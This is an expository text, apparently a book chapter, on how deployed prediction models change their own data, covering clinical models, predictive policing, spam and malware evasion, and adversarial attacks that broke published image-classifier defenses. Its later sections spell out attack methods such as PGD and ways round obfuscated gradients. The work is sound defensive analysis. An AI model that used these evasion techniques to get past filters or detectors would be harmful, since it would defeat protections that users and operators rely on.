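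A model that is highly accurate on old records can still harm patients, because the harm depends only on whose treatment changes and what the treatment would have done for them. Van Amsterdam and colleagues also simulated many combinations of risk and treatment effect. Harmful models sometimes raised the AUC by more than 0.1, even when the treatment helped on average and its effects were not extreme. The simulation doesn't measure how many hospitals use such a model, but some real scores have a similar purpose. For example, doctors use the Manchester score for small cell lung cancer to avoid overtreating patients with a poor outlook.

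Fybish and Susnjak describe the same danger with models that predict death. If a high predicted risk leads doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment, the patient's death enters the records as a correct prediction. Nobody can tell from those records whether the patient would have survived if treatment had continued.

### A useful model that seems to get worse

The opposite can happen when doctors treat the patients at highest risk. Suppose that without a preventive drug, 40 of 100 high-risk patients and 10 of 100 low-risk patients have heart attacks. The hospital deploys a model that identifies the high-risk group and gives the drug to everyone in it, which halves their heart attacks to 20. The AUC falls from 0.70 to 0.60 because the two groups now have more similar outcomes. A hospital that monitored only the AUC might withdraw the model, and heart attacks in the high-risk group would rise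 back to 40.

Whether a rising AUC is good news depends on what the model predicts and whom the hospital treated before. Van Amsterdam and colleagues work out every combination for a simple case with two groups of patients:

| Who gets treated under the model | Earlier policy | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with a good outlook | Treat everyone | Harm | Benefit |
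| Patients with a good outlook | Treat no one | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients at high risk | Treat everyone | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients at high risk | Treat no one | Harm | Benefit |

The radiotherapy example belongs in the first row and the heart drug in the last. Only one group's treatment changes in each case, so a rising AUC means either that the better-off group improved or that the worse-off group declined, depending on the earlier policy. The table assumes that the mix of patients stays the same and that the hospital used to treat everybody or nobody. Real hospitals usually treat only some patients, and their models use many features. The team therefore offers the table for checking whether a model deployed without proper testing has caused harm, and doesn't recommend it for evaluating new models.

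Another common measure is calibration. A model is calibrated if, among patients to whom it gives a 40% chance of an outcome, 40% go on to have it. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model calibrated on the old records stays calibrated after deployment only if it changed nobody's treatment, or changed it only where the treatment has no effect. A model that stays perfectly calibrated has therefore not improved patients' outcomes.

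In both invented examples, comparing predictions with outcomes for each group would reveal the change. In the first, the model predicted that 40% of patients with fast-growing tumors would survive, and 20% did. In the second, it predicted that 40% of the high-risk group would have heart attacks, and 20% did. Using the model harmed patients in the first example and helped them in the second. But changes unrelated to the model can produce the same gaps. If sicker patients start to arrive, for example, fewer may survive than predicted.

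### Retraining on patients whom a model has helped

A developer who sees a calibration gap may want to retrain the model. In the heart example, a model retrained on the new records predicts a 20% risk for the high-risk group, because the records include the effect of the drug. If the hospital treats only patients with a predicted risk above 25%, it will stop treating this group, and their heart attacks will go back up to 40. After the next retraining, the hospital gives them the drug again, and it continues to alternate between the two policies, as the traffic forecast does between jam and no jam.

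Akhil Vaid and colleagues (2023) simulated this kind of feedback in *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models in Health Care Settings*. According to Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?*, they used data from 130,000 critical care admissions at two health systems, in New York and Boston. Their models predicted death and acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, in the first five days of intensive care.

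They examined three situations. ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time in clinical settings* (2023) gives the losses:

| Situation | Loss |
|---|---|
| A hospital uses a mortality model and retrains it once | 9% to 39% of its specificity |
| A hospital uses a kidney injury model, then builds a mortality model | 8% to 15% of the mortality model's specificity |
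| A hospital uses both models at the same time | Each cuts the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28% |

Specificity is the share of patients without the outcome whom the model does not flag. It depends on the hospital's alarm threshold, so the comparison needs a fixed sensitivity, which is the share of patients with the outcome whom the model flags. HealthDay's *No Universally Effective Model Updating Approach Available in ICU Setting* gives a fixed sensitivity of 90% for the retrained mortality model.

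Lower specificity means more false alarms. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients die and the original model has a specificity of 80%. It correctly flags 90 of the patients who die and wrongly flags 180 of the 900 who survive. If retraining cuts its specificity by a quarter, to 60%, it wrongly flags 360 survivors. Staff then have 450 alarms to answer instead of 270, and the number of correct alarms is still 90.

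In the second situation, a new model is trained on records that a different model has affected. Acting on an alarm from a kidney injury model may also prevent a death, so the records contain patients who looked likely to die but survived because somebody intervened. A mortality model trained on those records learns to predict a fairly low risk of death for such patients. Its developers may not know that the kidney model was in use.

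These losses come from a simulation, so they depend on how Vaid's team assumed doctors respond to alarms. Developers have also met the problem in practice. Scotland gives general practitioners a score called SPARRA, which predicts emergency hospital admissions. *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission*, which describes the score's fourth version, warns about performative effects because doctors could already see the third. The fourth version was therefore trained on patients whom doctors might have helped because of the third, and it could rate such patients as safe, as in the readmission example.

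### What hospitals would need to record

Guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration and the European Medicines Agency covers monitoring after deployment, but van Amsterdam and colleagues find that it focuses on predictive performance. Tracking treatments and patient outcomes separately for important groups would reveal more. In the radiotherapy example, counting how many patients with fast-growing tumors survived would have shown the harm at once.

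Outside changes can still distort the comparison over time. ACP Internist reports that during the first wave of COVID-19, one hospital temporarily turned off its alerts for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, because the pandemic had changed the pattern of alarms. If a hospital had introduced a model in early 2020 and compared deaths before and after, the difference would mostly have reflected the virus. Van Amsterdam's team therefore prefers a trial that gives the model to randomly chosen caregivers, the same design as the lender's randomized branches.

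Vaid's team recommends that hospitals also log which predictions influenced care. With such a log, a developer could avoid treating a prevented death as evidence that the patient was never at risk. Leaving those patients out of the training data would remove the high-risk cases that are most useful for the model to learn from. Developers could instead predict what would happen to each patient with and without the treatment, but that requires large trials with detailed patient data, or records of every factor that influenced both the treatment and the outcome.

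### Dropout scores in Wisconsin

Schools face the same problem when they help students who might drop out. Wisconsin's education department ran its Dropout Early Warning System from 2012 to 2023, scoring middle school students on more than 40 features, according to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025). Twice a year, schools received a list that marked each student green for low risk, yellow for moderate or red for high, according to Route Fifty's *Takeaways from our investigation into Wisconsin’s racially inequitable dropout algorithm* (2023).

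A cutoff like this lets researchers estimate the label's effect by comparing students just on either side of it, as with the lender's "low risk" and "high risk" labels. In the Wisconsin data, which Farina and Perdomo cite as a real case of a jump, students just below the cutoff were more likely to graduate than students just above it.

In *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2025) estimate that Wisconsin's system for predicting which students will drop out may have raised graduation rates by a single-digit percentage, but they can't reliably rule out that it had no effect. They also question whether schools need individual scores. Dropping out depends so heavily on a student's surroundings that, they argue, a rule using only information about schools and districts could direct help about as efficiently as individual scores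 do.

The state's records don't show what caused any improvement. The department gave schools no instructions on how to act on a score, and nobody systematically collected data on what they did, so a red label could have led to tutoring, a phone call home or nothing. This also makes the model's mistakes hard to count. If a student with a red label graduates, the prediction looks like a false alarm whether tutoring helped or the student would have graduated anyway.

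### Poverty scores in Colombia

In Colombia, an eligibility rule for social programs changed the data that went into families' scores. The government used a household survey called SISBEN to give each family a score from 0 to 100, with lower scores for poorer families. Families below a cutoff qualified for the programs. Adriana Camacho and Emily Conover (2011), in *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, studied how the distribution of scores changed over time.

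At first the number of families changed smoothly across the cutoff. When the scoring formula was released to local officials, a sharp drop appeared at the cutoff, with many families scoring just below it and far fewer just above. The drop was larger where mayoral elections were more competitive, which suggests that some officials were using eligibility to win votes. Even before the release, some local politicians had timed the household interviews around elections.

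Strategic classification predicts this pile-up, and, as with the New York exams, the people who recorded the data probably caused it. If a family's true score is 52 and an official records answers that bring it to 46, the file describes the household as poorer than it is. Moving the cutoff wouldn't correct the file, and officials who still had the formula could adjust answers to meet the new one.

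The bunching is much stronger evidence of manipulation than a gradual fall in average scores would be. A recession could lower the average by making families poorer, but there is no reason it would make scores bunch just below the eligibility line. The bunching doesn't show which families had false scores, though, because some of those just below the line really did qualify.

### Patrols that produce their own evidence

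Police departments use predictive policing software to decide where to send patrols, based partly on past crime records. Patrols then discover crimes where they go, and those crimes enter the records. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) studies this loop with a mathematical model rather than field records.

The model uses an urn containing red and black balls, one color for each of two neighborhoods. Each day works as follows:

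1. Someone draws a ball at random and puts it back. Its color decides where the day's only patrol goes.
2. The patrol discovers a crime with a probability equal to that neighborhood's true crime rate.
3. If it discovers one, another ball of the same color goes into the urn.

Suppose the true crime rates are 10% in neighborhood A and 11% in neighborhood B. Sending patrols in proportion to crime would put 52.4% of them in B. If the urn starts with equal numbers of balls for A and B, the chance that the next added ball is B's is also 52.4%. But that chance rises to 62.3% when B's share of the urn reaches 60%, and to 90.8% when the share reaches 90%. The chance always exceeds B's current share, so the share keeps drifting upward, and Ensign and colleagues prove that in the long run every patrol goes to B.

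If both neighborhoods have the same crime rate, the urn settles on a random split that depends on its starting contents and the early draws. If it starts with one ball of each color, every split is equally likely. The police then cannot learn from their own records that the crime rates are the same.

The team also ran the urn with data from Oakland, California, using past police records to set the starting balls and estimates of drug use to set the true crime rates. The neighborhood with the most recorded incidents should have received 56.7% of patrols when paired with the second-ranked one, and 61.0% when paired with a randomly chosen one. It ended up with 100% in both simulations. Adding crimes reported by residents, with the same weight as those discovered by patrols, brought the shares closer to the true ones but did not fully correct them.

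A model that sends every patrol to one neighborhood is performatively stable, because all newly discovered crimes come from that neighborhood and retraining on them produces the same forecast. Its accuracy on those records would also look excellent, since no patrols elsewhere would find any crimes it missed.

Ensign and colleagues propose discarding records of discovered crimes in proportion to how often patrols visit each neighborhood. Suppose neighborhoods A and B both have a 10% crime rate, and 90 of 100 patrols go to A. Patrols will discover about 9 crimes in A and 1 in B. Dropping 90% of A's records and 10% of B's leaves both with 0.9 records on average. In the simulations, this filter moved the urn model toward the correct shares. It also kept PredPol, a commercial system, fluctuating around those shares, although the results remained noisy.

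The repair changes only the data that goes into the model, so a police department could use it without changing the software. But the proof assumes that patrols discover crimes, and residents report them, at rates that match the true crime rates. If officers record more minor offenses in one neighborhood than in another, correcting for patrol frequency doesn't remove that bias. The simulation shows how such systems can fail, but it doesn't establish how far patrols in any real city have drifted.

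### Google Flu Trends

A model's data can also change because the model's owner changes something other than the model. Google Flu Trends used the number of flu-related searches to estimate the share of US doctor visits that were for flu-like illness. David Lazer, Ryan Kennedy and colleagues report in *The Parable of Google Flu* (2014) that by February 2013 it was predicting more than double the share that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) had measured. It overestimated flu in 100 of the 108 weeks starting in August 2011.

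Lazer and colleagues identify changes to Google's search engine as a likely cause. Google had begun to suggest more search terms to users and to return possible diagnoses when they searched for symptoms. Someone who searched for "cough" could then be led to search for flu, which raised the count without any more people being ill. Google was therefore changing the behavior that its own model measured, even if the flu forecasts influenced no one. Its search engineers had no reason to keep the flu model's inputs constant.

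The team couldn't replay the same period with the old search engine, so it couldn't establish exactly how much of the error each change caused. The original model was also prone to error because Google had chosen its search terms from millions of candidates to match a short series of flu data, which made chance matches likely. A simple forecast from the CDC's figures, which arrive about two weeks late, did better than Google's estimates. The CDC's count came from doctors' reports instead of searches, so changes to the search engine could not hide the error.

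## Records from spam, malware and content filters

Spammers, malware authors and people who post banned content change what they send because a filter blocks it, whereas Google's engineers changed the flu model's data by accident. Spam has the longest record of such changes because researchers have kept old messages and old versions of a filter.

Calton Pu and Steve Webb tracked spammers' techniques over about three years in *Observed Trends in Spam Construction Techniques* (2006). They used SpamAssassin, a free filter with hundreds of rules that each check for one sign of spam, such as a misspelling of "Viagra". For each of 495 rules, they measured the share of each month's spam that matched it, then grouped the rules by how that share changed over time. *Spam Construction Trends*, by Irwin and Friedman, reports those results and repeats the study on 169,274 messages received in South Africa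 between 2003 and 2007.

| What happened to the technique | Pu and Webb | Irwin and Friedman |
|---|---|---|
| Died out or nearly did | 236 (48%) | 316 (51%) |
| Survived at a steady level | 64 (13%) | 197 (31%) |
| Fluctuated or followed no single trend | 195 (39%) | 111 (18%) |

Pu and Webb and Irwin and Friedman both found that about half the techniques died out, but the agreement is weaker than it looks because Pu and Webb didn't publish their sorting procedure and Irwin and Friedman had to invent one. Irwin and Friedman also counted a rule as extinct if it matched almost nothing throughout, so their count includes techniques that spammers had abandoned before 2003.

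### Old filters against new spam

Each study used a single version of the filter, so neither could compare spam before and after a repair. In *Exploring the Spam Arms Race to Characterize Spam Evolution*, Calais Guerra, Guedes and colleagues ran six versions of SpamAssassin, released from 2002 to 2009, on 2.2 million messages dated from 1998 to 2010. The messages came from spam traps, which are addresses that nobody uses for real mail.

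The rules introduced in each release except the newest matched less and less spam in the years after it came out. The January 2007 release matched the most rules of any release on more than 65% of the spam messages from 2006, but on less than 30% of those from 2007.

Calais Guerra and colleagues conclude that spammers start to drop their tactics as soon as a SpamAssassin release appears. But because developers write rules by studying recent spam, each release would do best on the previous year's messages even if spam changed for unrelated reasons. For example, HTML tricks, which use a web page's formatting code to disguise words, started to become less common at the end of 2003. SpamAssassin's rules against them arrived in June 2004, so those rules can't have started the decline, though other filters may have.

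Comparing two tricks over the same period gives better evidence. In 2003, 5% of the spam sent to Hotmail, Microsoft's mail service, spelled ordinary letters as HTML character codes. Genuine mail rarely does this, so the trick was easy to detect, and it vanished by 2004 after filters began checking for it. Spammers could also split words with invisible HTML tags in many ways, which were harder to detect. That trick grew from 7% to 15% of Hotmail's spam in the same year. Some new Hotmail defenses worked well on old mail, but spammers adapted within a week of deployment. They could do this because anyone could open a Hotmail account and send it test messages until one got through.

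Repairs to SpamAssassin took much longer. One kind of spam, which made up 36% of the collection, became the most common around 2004. The releases of 2004 and 2005 caught 2% and 22% of it, and only the 2007 release caught nearly all. Calais Guerra and colleagues found that developers mainly wrote rules for kinds of spam that had reached about 10% of the total, so a new technique could spread for years before they wrote rules for it.

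### What spammers gave up and what they kept

Most of the techniques that disappeared were easy for spammers to give up. The share of spam with invalid dates fell from 23% to 4% after SpamAssassin began to detect them, and the share with subject lines in capital letters fell from 13% to 1%.

A separate list gives ten techniques that persisted or grew, and five of them involve the greeting with which a sending computer identifies itself to the receiving one. One such greeting, a string of numbers where a name should be, rose from 2% of spam to 9% after the rule against it appeared, probably because spammers were sending more mail through hijacked home computers, which often identify themselves this way. Spammers can easily change a subject line, but it is harder for them to do without these computers. This fits the adversarial classification game, in which a filter does best with features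 that are hard for spammers to change.

A spam technique can survive even when filters catch it. In 2010 almost half of all spam was still of the kind that the 2007 release had learned to catch, and another 20% was of an older kind that most releases recognized. Some senders may have used outdated software, and others may have hoped to reach people with outdated filters.

Old techniques can also return. The share of spam that the 2007 rules caught best rose again in 2010, and Calais Guerra and colleagues suggest that spammers had noticed a weakness in the 2009 release, which had removed 253 of the 636 earlier rules. Removing a rule that no longer matches anything simplifies a filter, but the rule may be what keeps spammers from using the technique it detects. The team recommends combining old filters with new ones.

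### Whether filtering reduced spam

Calais Guerra and colleagues sorted the messages into four groups by which releases caught them. Weighting the detection rates by group size shows that the 2002 release caught about 30% of all the messages, the 2005 release about 44% and the 2009 release about 87%. Developers therefore made net progress against spammers, since the later rules caught most old tricks as well as new ones.

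These totals overstate how well the filter protected users at the time. Most of the messages were older than the 2009 release, and its developers had years of this spam to study. The collection also contains no genuine mail, so a filter that blocked everything would have scored 100%.

Spammers could respond to filters by sending more. Spam was about 10% of email in 1998, and Irwin and Friedman cite an estimate of up to 80% a decade later. For a person who gets 100 genuine messages a week, a rise from 10% to 80% would mean going from about 11 spam messages a week to 400. A filter that stops 97% of the 400 lets 12 through, about as many as the person would have received in 1998 without a filter. With no filter, all 400 would reach the inbox, though spammers might have sent fewer if each message had been more likely to arrive.

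Evading filters could also reduce the number of messages a spammer could send. Zeller (2006), in *The Fight Against V1 at gra (and Other Spam)*, described spammers who promoted cheap shares by putting the text into pictures that filters couldn't read. The pictures made the messages much larger, so the same bandwidth carried fewer of them. If a picture takes ten times the bandwidth and is ten times as likely to get through, no more messages reach inboxes than before. Spammers' other expenses were low, and in the mid-2000s they could rent a hijacked computer for about $3 a month.

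Wang, Irani and Pu studied 15 years of spam up to 2013 in *Is Email Business Dying?* and found that it was still changing. Google (2023) described spammers who evade Gmail's filter with invisible characters, stuffed keywords and homoglyphs, which are characters that look alike, such as the Latin and Cyrillic "a". Its engineers responded with RETVec, a new way of converting text into numbers for a classifier. The Hacker News' *Defense Against Spam and Malicious Emails* (2023) reports Google's figures of a spam detection rate 38% above the baseline and 19.4% fewer false positives. A filter that already caught more than about 72% of spam couldn't raise its detection rate by 38%, so the baseline was probably measured on one part of Gmail's defenses or on a difficult subset of mail. The figures don't show how long the gain lasted once spammers began to adapt.

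### Malware detectors tested in order of time

Malware detectors can appear to withstand change if researchers test them on shuffled data. *TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018) examined two well-known research detectors for Android phones, DREBIN and MaMaDroid, using 129,728 apps from 2014 to 2016, about 10% of them malware.

The usual test, ten-fold cross-validation, shuffles the apps and splits them into ten parts. The detector trains on nine parts and is tested on the tenth, and this repeats until every part has been tested. The detector can therefore train on apps newer than those it is tested on. Its training data also usually includes a relative of each malicious test app, because malware comes in families that share code. A realistic test trains the detector on apps from 2014 and tests it on apps from 2015 and 2016.

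The team measured F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged apps that are malware) and recall (the share of malware that the detector flags):

| Detector | F1, shuffled | F1, in order of time |
|---|---|---|
| DREBIN | 0.91 | 0.58 |
| MaMaDroid | 0.83 | 0.32 |

For example, a detector that catches 58 of 100 malicious apps and wrongly flags 42 harmless ones has an F1 of 0.58.

The share of malware in the data also affects the scores. When malware made up 90% of both the training and the test apps, the detectors scored 0.94 and 0.96, even when trained on older apps and tested on newer ones. But a program that calls every app malware would score 0.95 on that test, and only 0.18 on a test with 10% malware.

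Newer detectors lose accuracy too. *Moirae* (2026) tested several that had trained on apps from 2011 to 2016. One of them, CL-Malware, fell from 92% accuracy on 2017 apps to 62% on 2021 apps. *MARD* (2026) reports 71% for the same detector in 2021, so the size of the fall depends on the choice of apps and the setup. *LAMDA* (2025), a collection of over a million apps, and *McNdroid* (2026) extend the record to 2025 and find that detectors get worse over time. In *McNdroid*, combining an app's code, its behavior in a test environment and its internal structure worked better than any one alone when there was a long gap between training and testing.

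*Moirae* and *MARD* propose systems of AI agents that reason about what an app does, and report accuracies of about 91% and 93% on recent apps in their tests. But if the underlying language models were trained on text written after 2021, that text may have described the malware in the test, which would bring back the flaw that Pendlebury and colleagues identified. *Moirae* also caught only about 77% of the malware from 2021. Some malicious apps act only under certain conditions and did nothing harmful while the system was monitoring them.

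*TESSERACT* (2024), an extended version of the earlier study, found that detectors may not perform consistently over time, even after retraining.

### Ordinary software change

Not all of this decline comes from evasion. *Detecting Concept Drift in Evolving Malware Families Using Rule-Based Classifier Representations* (2026) describes three ways malware changes. Malware writers fix bugs and add functions, as other programmers do. The compilers and libraries they use change. They also disguise their programs, for example by encrypting the code, to get past detectors.

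*Fast & Furious* (2022) traces some of the change in Android malware to changes in Android itself. Malware authors adopted new functions as Android added them and stopped using old ones after Android withdrew them. A detector that had learned to associate an old function with malware could then no longer rely on it, even though the change was not an attempt to evade detection.

Comparing malware with harmless apps can help separate evasion from other causes of change, because developers of harmless apps use the same changing tools but have little reason to evade a detector. *A Survey of Machine Learning Methods and Challenges for Windows Malware Classification* (2020) reports that both kinds of program drift, and that malware drifts faster because malware writers try to avoid detection. As an invented example, if 10% of the features of harmless apps and 16% of the features of malware changed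 in a year, evasion might account for the extra 6 percentage points. This estimate is rough because malware also changes for other reasons, such as when one criminal group quits and another with different code takes its place.

The detector under test may have caused none of the evasion. DREBIN and MaMaDroid are research detectors, and malware authors have much more reason to evade the commercial scanners on people's phones. In performative prediction terms, most of the shift in these two detectors' data was probably exogenous.

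### Misspelled hashtags

People who post banned content can also adapt by changing a word's spelling. Stewart, Chancellor and colleagues (2017), in *#anorexia, #anarexia, #anarexyia*, studied more than two million Instagram posts from a community that promotes eating disorders and found that spelling variants became more frequent over time. A spelling can also move further from the original, as the three tags in the title show.

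A platform that blocks each variant spelling as it appears will always be behind. Changing one letter of "anorexia" gives 200 possible spellings, and changing two gives 17,500 more. The platform could instead block every tag within two letters of the original, but a filter that allowed for two missing letters would also block "anoxia", a medical term for a lack of oxygen. Some users replace the word altogether, as when people write "unalive" for "kill", and comparing spellings won't catch that.

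Evasion explains only part of the growth in variants. Stewart and colleagues note that distinctive spelling also helps a community build solidarity and set itself apart from outsiders, so variants might have spread to some extent even if Instagram had restricted nothing. Comparing them with variants of the same community's unrestricted tags would help to separate the two motives.

### Speed, cost and harm compared

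| | How soon evasion followed | What it cost the evaders | Whether filters reduced harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | Within a week for some repairs at Hotmail, about a year for SpamAssassin releases | Little for a new subject line, more for picture messages | Probably, since filters stopped most spam, but spammers sent far more of it |
| Android malware | Detectors got much worse within two years, but the tests don't date any one evasion | Work to disguise code, and fewer victims if the code waits for a trigger | Unclear, because the studies count apps and not infected phones |
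| Instagram tags | Variants grew more frequent over time, with no measured delay after each restriction | Posts are harder to find for people who search for the usual spelling | Unclear, because counts of variants don't show how many people saw the posts |

Evasion is probably fastest in spam because testing a message takes little effort. A malware author has to keep the program working, and a community evading a content filter has to agree on a new spelling, since a tag that nobody else uses brings no readers.

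Filters may still have done some good in the two fields where their effect on harm is unclear. For example, restricting a tag would have helped if it halved the number of newcomers who found the posts, even while existing members used more and more variants of the tag.

### Attacks that nobody recorded

All these records contain only the attacks that somebody noticed. Drawing conclusions from them without allowing for unnoticed attacks is a form of survivorship bias.

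In malware research, the selection also makes some labels wrong. Pendlebury and colleagues counted an app as malware if at least four antivirus programs flagged it, and as harmless if none did. Malware that every scanner missed therefore counts as harmless. Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 apps in a test are malware, and every scanner misses 100 of those. A perfect detector would flag all 1,000, but the test would count 100 of them as false alarms and give it a precision of 90%. A detector that missed the same 100 apps and made no other errors would get a perfect score.

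The team also left out the apps that only one to three scanners flagged, about 13% of the source collection, because counting them as malware or as harmless could put some detectors at a disadvantage. These are probably among the hardest cases to judge. The researchers avoided the newest apps because scanners' verdicts take about a year to settle, although a detector on someone's phone has to classify an app immediately.

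Spam traps avoid some of this bias because they accept everything, but they miss spam sent only to carefully chosen people. Other collections contain only spam that got past a filter. Part of Irwin and Friedman's data, for example, came from a mail system for schools and held only spam that had passed checks on another server. A technique that those checks always stopped would look abandoned in this part of the data even if spammers used it every day. Researchers who use SpamAssassin rules to count techniques also miss any trick that no rule describes. Logs of jailbreak attempts on chatbots have similar gaps.

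A mail provider can estimate how much spam its filter misses by having people check a random sample of delivered messages. If it delivers 100,000 messages a day and reviewers find 20 spam messages in a sample of 1,000, the filter is missing about 2,000 a day. Sampling can't count the messages that spammers decided not to send because they expected the filter to stop them, so records of attacks can understate a filter's benefit as well as its failures.

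## Attacks on published defenses for image classifiers

Research on image classifiers, which sort pictures into classes such as "cat" or "truck", gives a fuller record of how defenses fail than collections of spam and malware do. Researchers publish how a defense works and how much protection they measured, and others can attack it and publish the results. Three re-evaluations, from 2017, 2018 and 2020, covered 32 defenses and found 30 of them weaker than originally reported.

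The attacks use adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly so that a classifier mislabels them, though a person would still see the same thing.

### How a gradient finds an adversarial example

CIFAR-10, a standard test collection, contains 60,000 color pictures of ten kinds of object. Each picture is 32 by 32 pixels with three color values per pixel, or 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1. Researchers commonly let the attacker change each number by up to 8/255, about 3% of the full range. Such changes are hard to see, but their effects on the classifier's scores add up. As an invented example, suppose a classifier scores a picture 5 points higher for "cat" than for "dog", and changing any of the numbers shifts this gap by 0.1 points per unit of change. Changing one number by 8/255 narrows the gap by only about 0.003 points. Changing all 3,072 in the harmful direction narrows it by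 about 9.6 points, so the classifier labels the picture "dog".

To find the harmful directions, the attacker uses the gradient, which gives the slope of the model's loss for each number. Training uses gradients to adjust the parameters so that the loss falls. The attacker keeps the parameters fixed and adjusts the picture so that the loss rises. The most common method, projected gradient descent (PGD), works as follows:

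1. Start from a random point within the permitted distance of the original picture.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to each number in the picture.
3. Move each number a small step in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Pull back any number that has moved past the limit, and return to step 2.

In symbols, one round is

x_{i+1} = Proj(x_i + α · sign(∇ₓ L(x_i, y)))

where y is the correct class, α is the step size and Proj pulls the picture back within the limit. Attackers may run hundreds or thousands of rounds. Robust accuracy is the share of test pictures that the model still classifies correctly under attack. An undefended network that gets 95% of CIFAR-10 right can fall to 0%.

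Some attacks instead search for the smallest change to an image that makes the classifier mislabel it. Researchers then measure a defense by how much it increases the average size of this change, called the distortion.

### Why a defense can pass its authors' tests

A failed attack proves only that this particular search found nothing, so measured robust accuracy is an upper limit on the true figure.

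A search for pictures that fool a classifier can fail for reasons unrelated to robustness. For example, a defense might round every pixel value to the nearest tenth before classifying the picture. A tiny change to a pixel usually doesn't change its rounded value, so the gradient is zero and PGD has no direction to follow. Pictures that fool the classifier still exist, and an attacker can find them by ignoring the rounding step when computing the gradient.

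The search may also have the wrong goal. If a defense adds a detector that rejects suspicious pictures, an attack designed only to fool the classifier will often set off the detector. The paper may then report a high detection rate, although an attack designed to fool both might have succeeded.

### Ten detectors, 2017

By 2017 most attempts to make networks classify adversarial examples correctly had failed, and researchers had turned to detecting and rejecting these inputs. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detection methods from seven papers. They considered an attacker who doesn't know about the detector, one who knows everything about it, and one who knows how the defender built it but doesn't have its parameters.

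Six of the ten detectors did much worse than reported even against an attacker who didn't know about them, because Carlini and Wagner used a stronger standard attack than the original tests did. When the attacker knew the detector, five methods added no protection, three added a little, and two helped only on simple images such as the handwritten digits in MNIST.

One defense trained the network to assign adversarial examples to a separate class. On images of digits, it caught 98.5% of attacks by someone who didn't know about the defense. But when Carlini and Wagner ran the same attack directly on the protected network, every attempt succeeded, and the average distortion was only 10% larger than on the unprotected network.

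The strongest of the ten detectors classified each picture several times with random parts of the network switched off, and rejected the picture if the answers varied. It still caught 60% of the altered pictures from the first attack Carlini and Wagner designed for it. They traced the failure to the attack's objective, which varied over too wide a range for gradient descent to work well. After they rewrote the objective, the attack succeeded 98% of the time. If they had stopped after the first attempt, they would have reported a fairly strong defense. On CIFAR-10, the attack needed about five times the usual distortion, but people still couldn't see the changes.

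Keeping the detector's parameters secret helped little. An attacker facing the same defense on digits could train a substitute network on different data and use it to make images that fooled the real one 90% of the time, or 98% of the time with 15% more distortion.

### Seven of nine defenses at one conference, 2018

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined defenses accepted for the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine learning conference. They tested all nine that were claimed, without mathematical proof, to withstand an attacker with full access to the model. Their attacks stayed within the limits that each defense's paper set for an attacker.

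Seven of the nine relied on obfuscated gradients, meaning that their design made the gradient useless for an attacker without removing the adversarial examples. The new attacks defeated six completely and one partly. The partial success was against Defense-GAN, which replaces a picture with the closest one that a generative model can produce. The attack succeeded on 45% of digits. (One of the six was a method for characterizing adversarial examples that its authors hadn't intended as a defense.)

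The team found three kinds of obfuscated gradients and a remedy for each:

- **Shattered gradients** come from operations that have no useful slope. "Thermometer encoding", for example, turns a pixel value of 0.66 into the ten digits 1111110000, and a tiny change to the pixel usually flips none of them. The attacker classifies the picture with the real defense but substitutes a smooth approximation when computing the gradient.
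- **Stochastic gradients** come from randomness. If the defense resizes each picture by a random amount, a gradient computed for one size may be wrong for the next. The attacker averages the gradients over many random draws.
- **Vanishing or exploding gradients** come from very long chains of computation, such as running a picture repeatedly through a network to clean it. The gradient shrinks to almost nothing or becomes enormous. The attacker can rewrite the problem to avoid the chain, or use a smooth approximation here too.

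| Defense | Main source of the bad gradient | Accuracy under attack, as reported | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Shattered | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | Shattered | 80% | 30% |
| Rebuilding pictures from clean patches, and similar changes | Shattered and stochastic | over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | Stochastic | 32.8% | 0% |
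| PixelDefend, which cleans pictures with a generative model | Vanishing or exploding | 46% | 9% |

The rows use different image datasets and limits, so they can't be ranked. Some of the papers that proposed these defenses had considered stronger attacks and ruled them out. The paper that proposed random resizing had called an attack that averaged over more random choices "computationally impossible".

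### Thirteen defenses that had faced adaptive attacks, 2020

Defenses continued to fail after their authors began testing them with adaptive attacks, which are designed to break a specific defense. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports that the share of defenses tested this way rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. Tramèr and colleagues then re-evaluated thirteen defenses from three leading conferences, again assuming an attacker with full access, and found a successful attack on every one. They offered the original authors their code or adversarial examples, and the authors acknowledged that the attacks worked in all but one case, where nobody replied.

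The researchers who proposed the defenses had often tested them with an adaptive attack that broke an earlier defense, without changing it to fit the new one. The successful attacks were simpler than those the researchers had tried, and needed only well-known tools.

One defense keeps only the largest values in each layer of the network and sets the rest to zero. Its output jumps after even a tiny change to the picture, so the gradient at one point is of little use for predicting the output a short distance away. The original tests used 20 to 40 rounds of gradient descent, and pictures made to fool a separately trained copy. Tramèr and colleagues instead averaged the gradient over 20,000 random points near the picture, which cut accuracy on attacked pictures from a reported 13.1% to 0%. For a version that also used adversarial training, accuracy fell from 50.0% to 0.16%.

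Another defense adds random noise to a picture and rejects it if the model's scores change too much. It detects standard attacks because they produce pictures that are either barely misclassified or misclassified with unusual confidence. Tramèr and colleagues instead altered each picture until the model's scores matched those of an ordinary picture from another class. The defense caught 17% of these pictures, compared with 71.4% of attacks in its original tests. When the team also made the pictures robust to noise, the defense caught none.

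In a third case, the defense drew random numbers for each classification, and the scores varied so much that it misclassified an unaltered picture 5% to 10% of the time. An attacker only had to keep submitting the same picture until the model got it wrong. The defender can reduce the variation by drawing more random numbers, but each classification then takes more computing.

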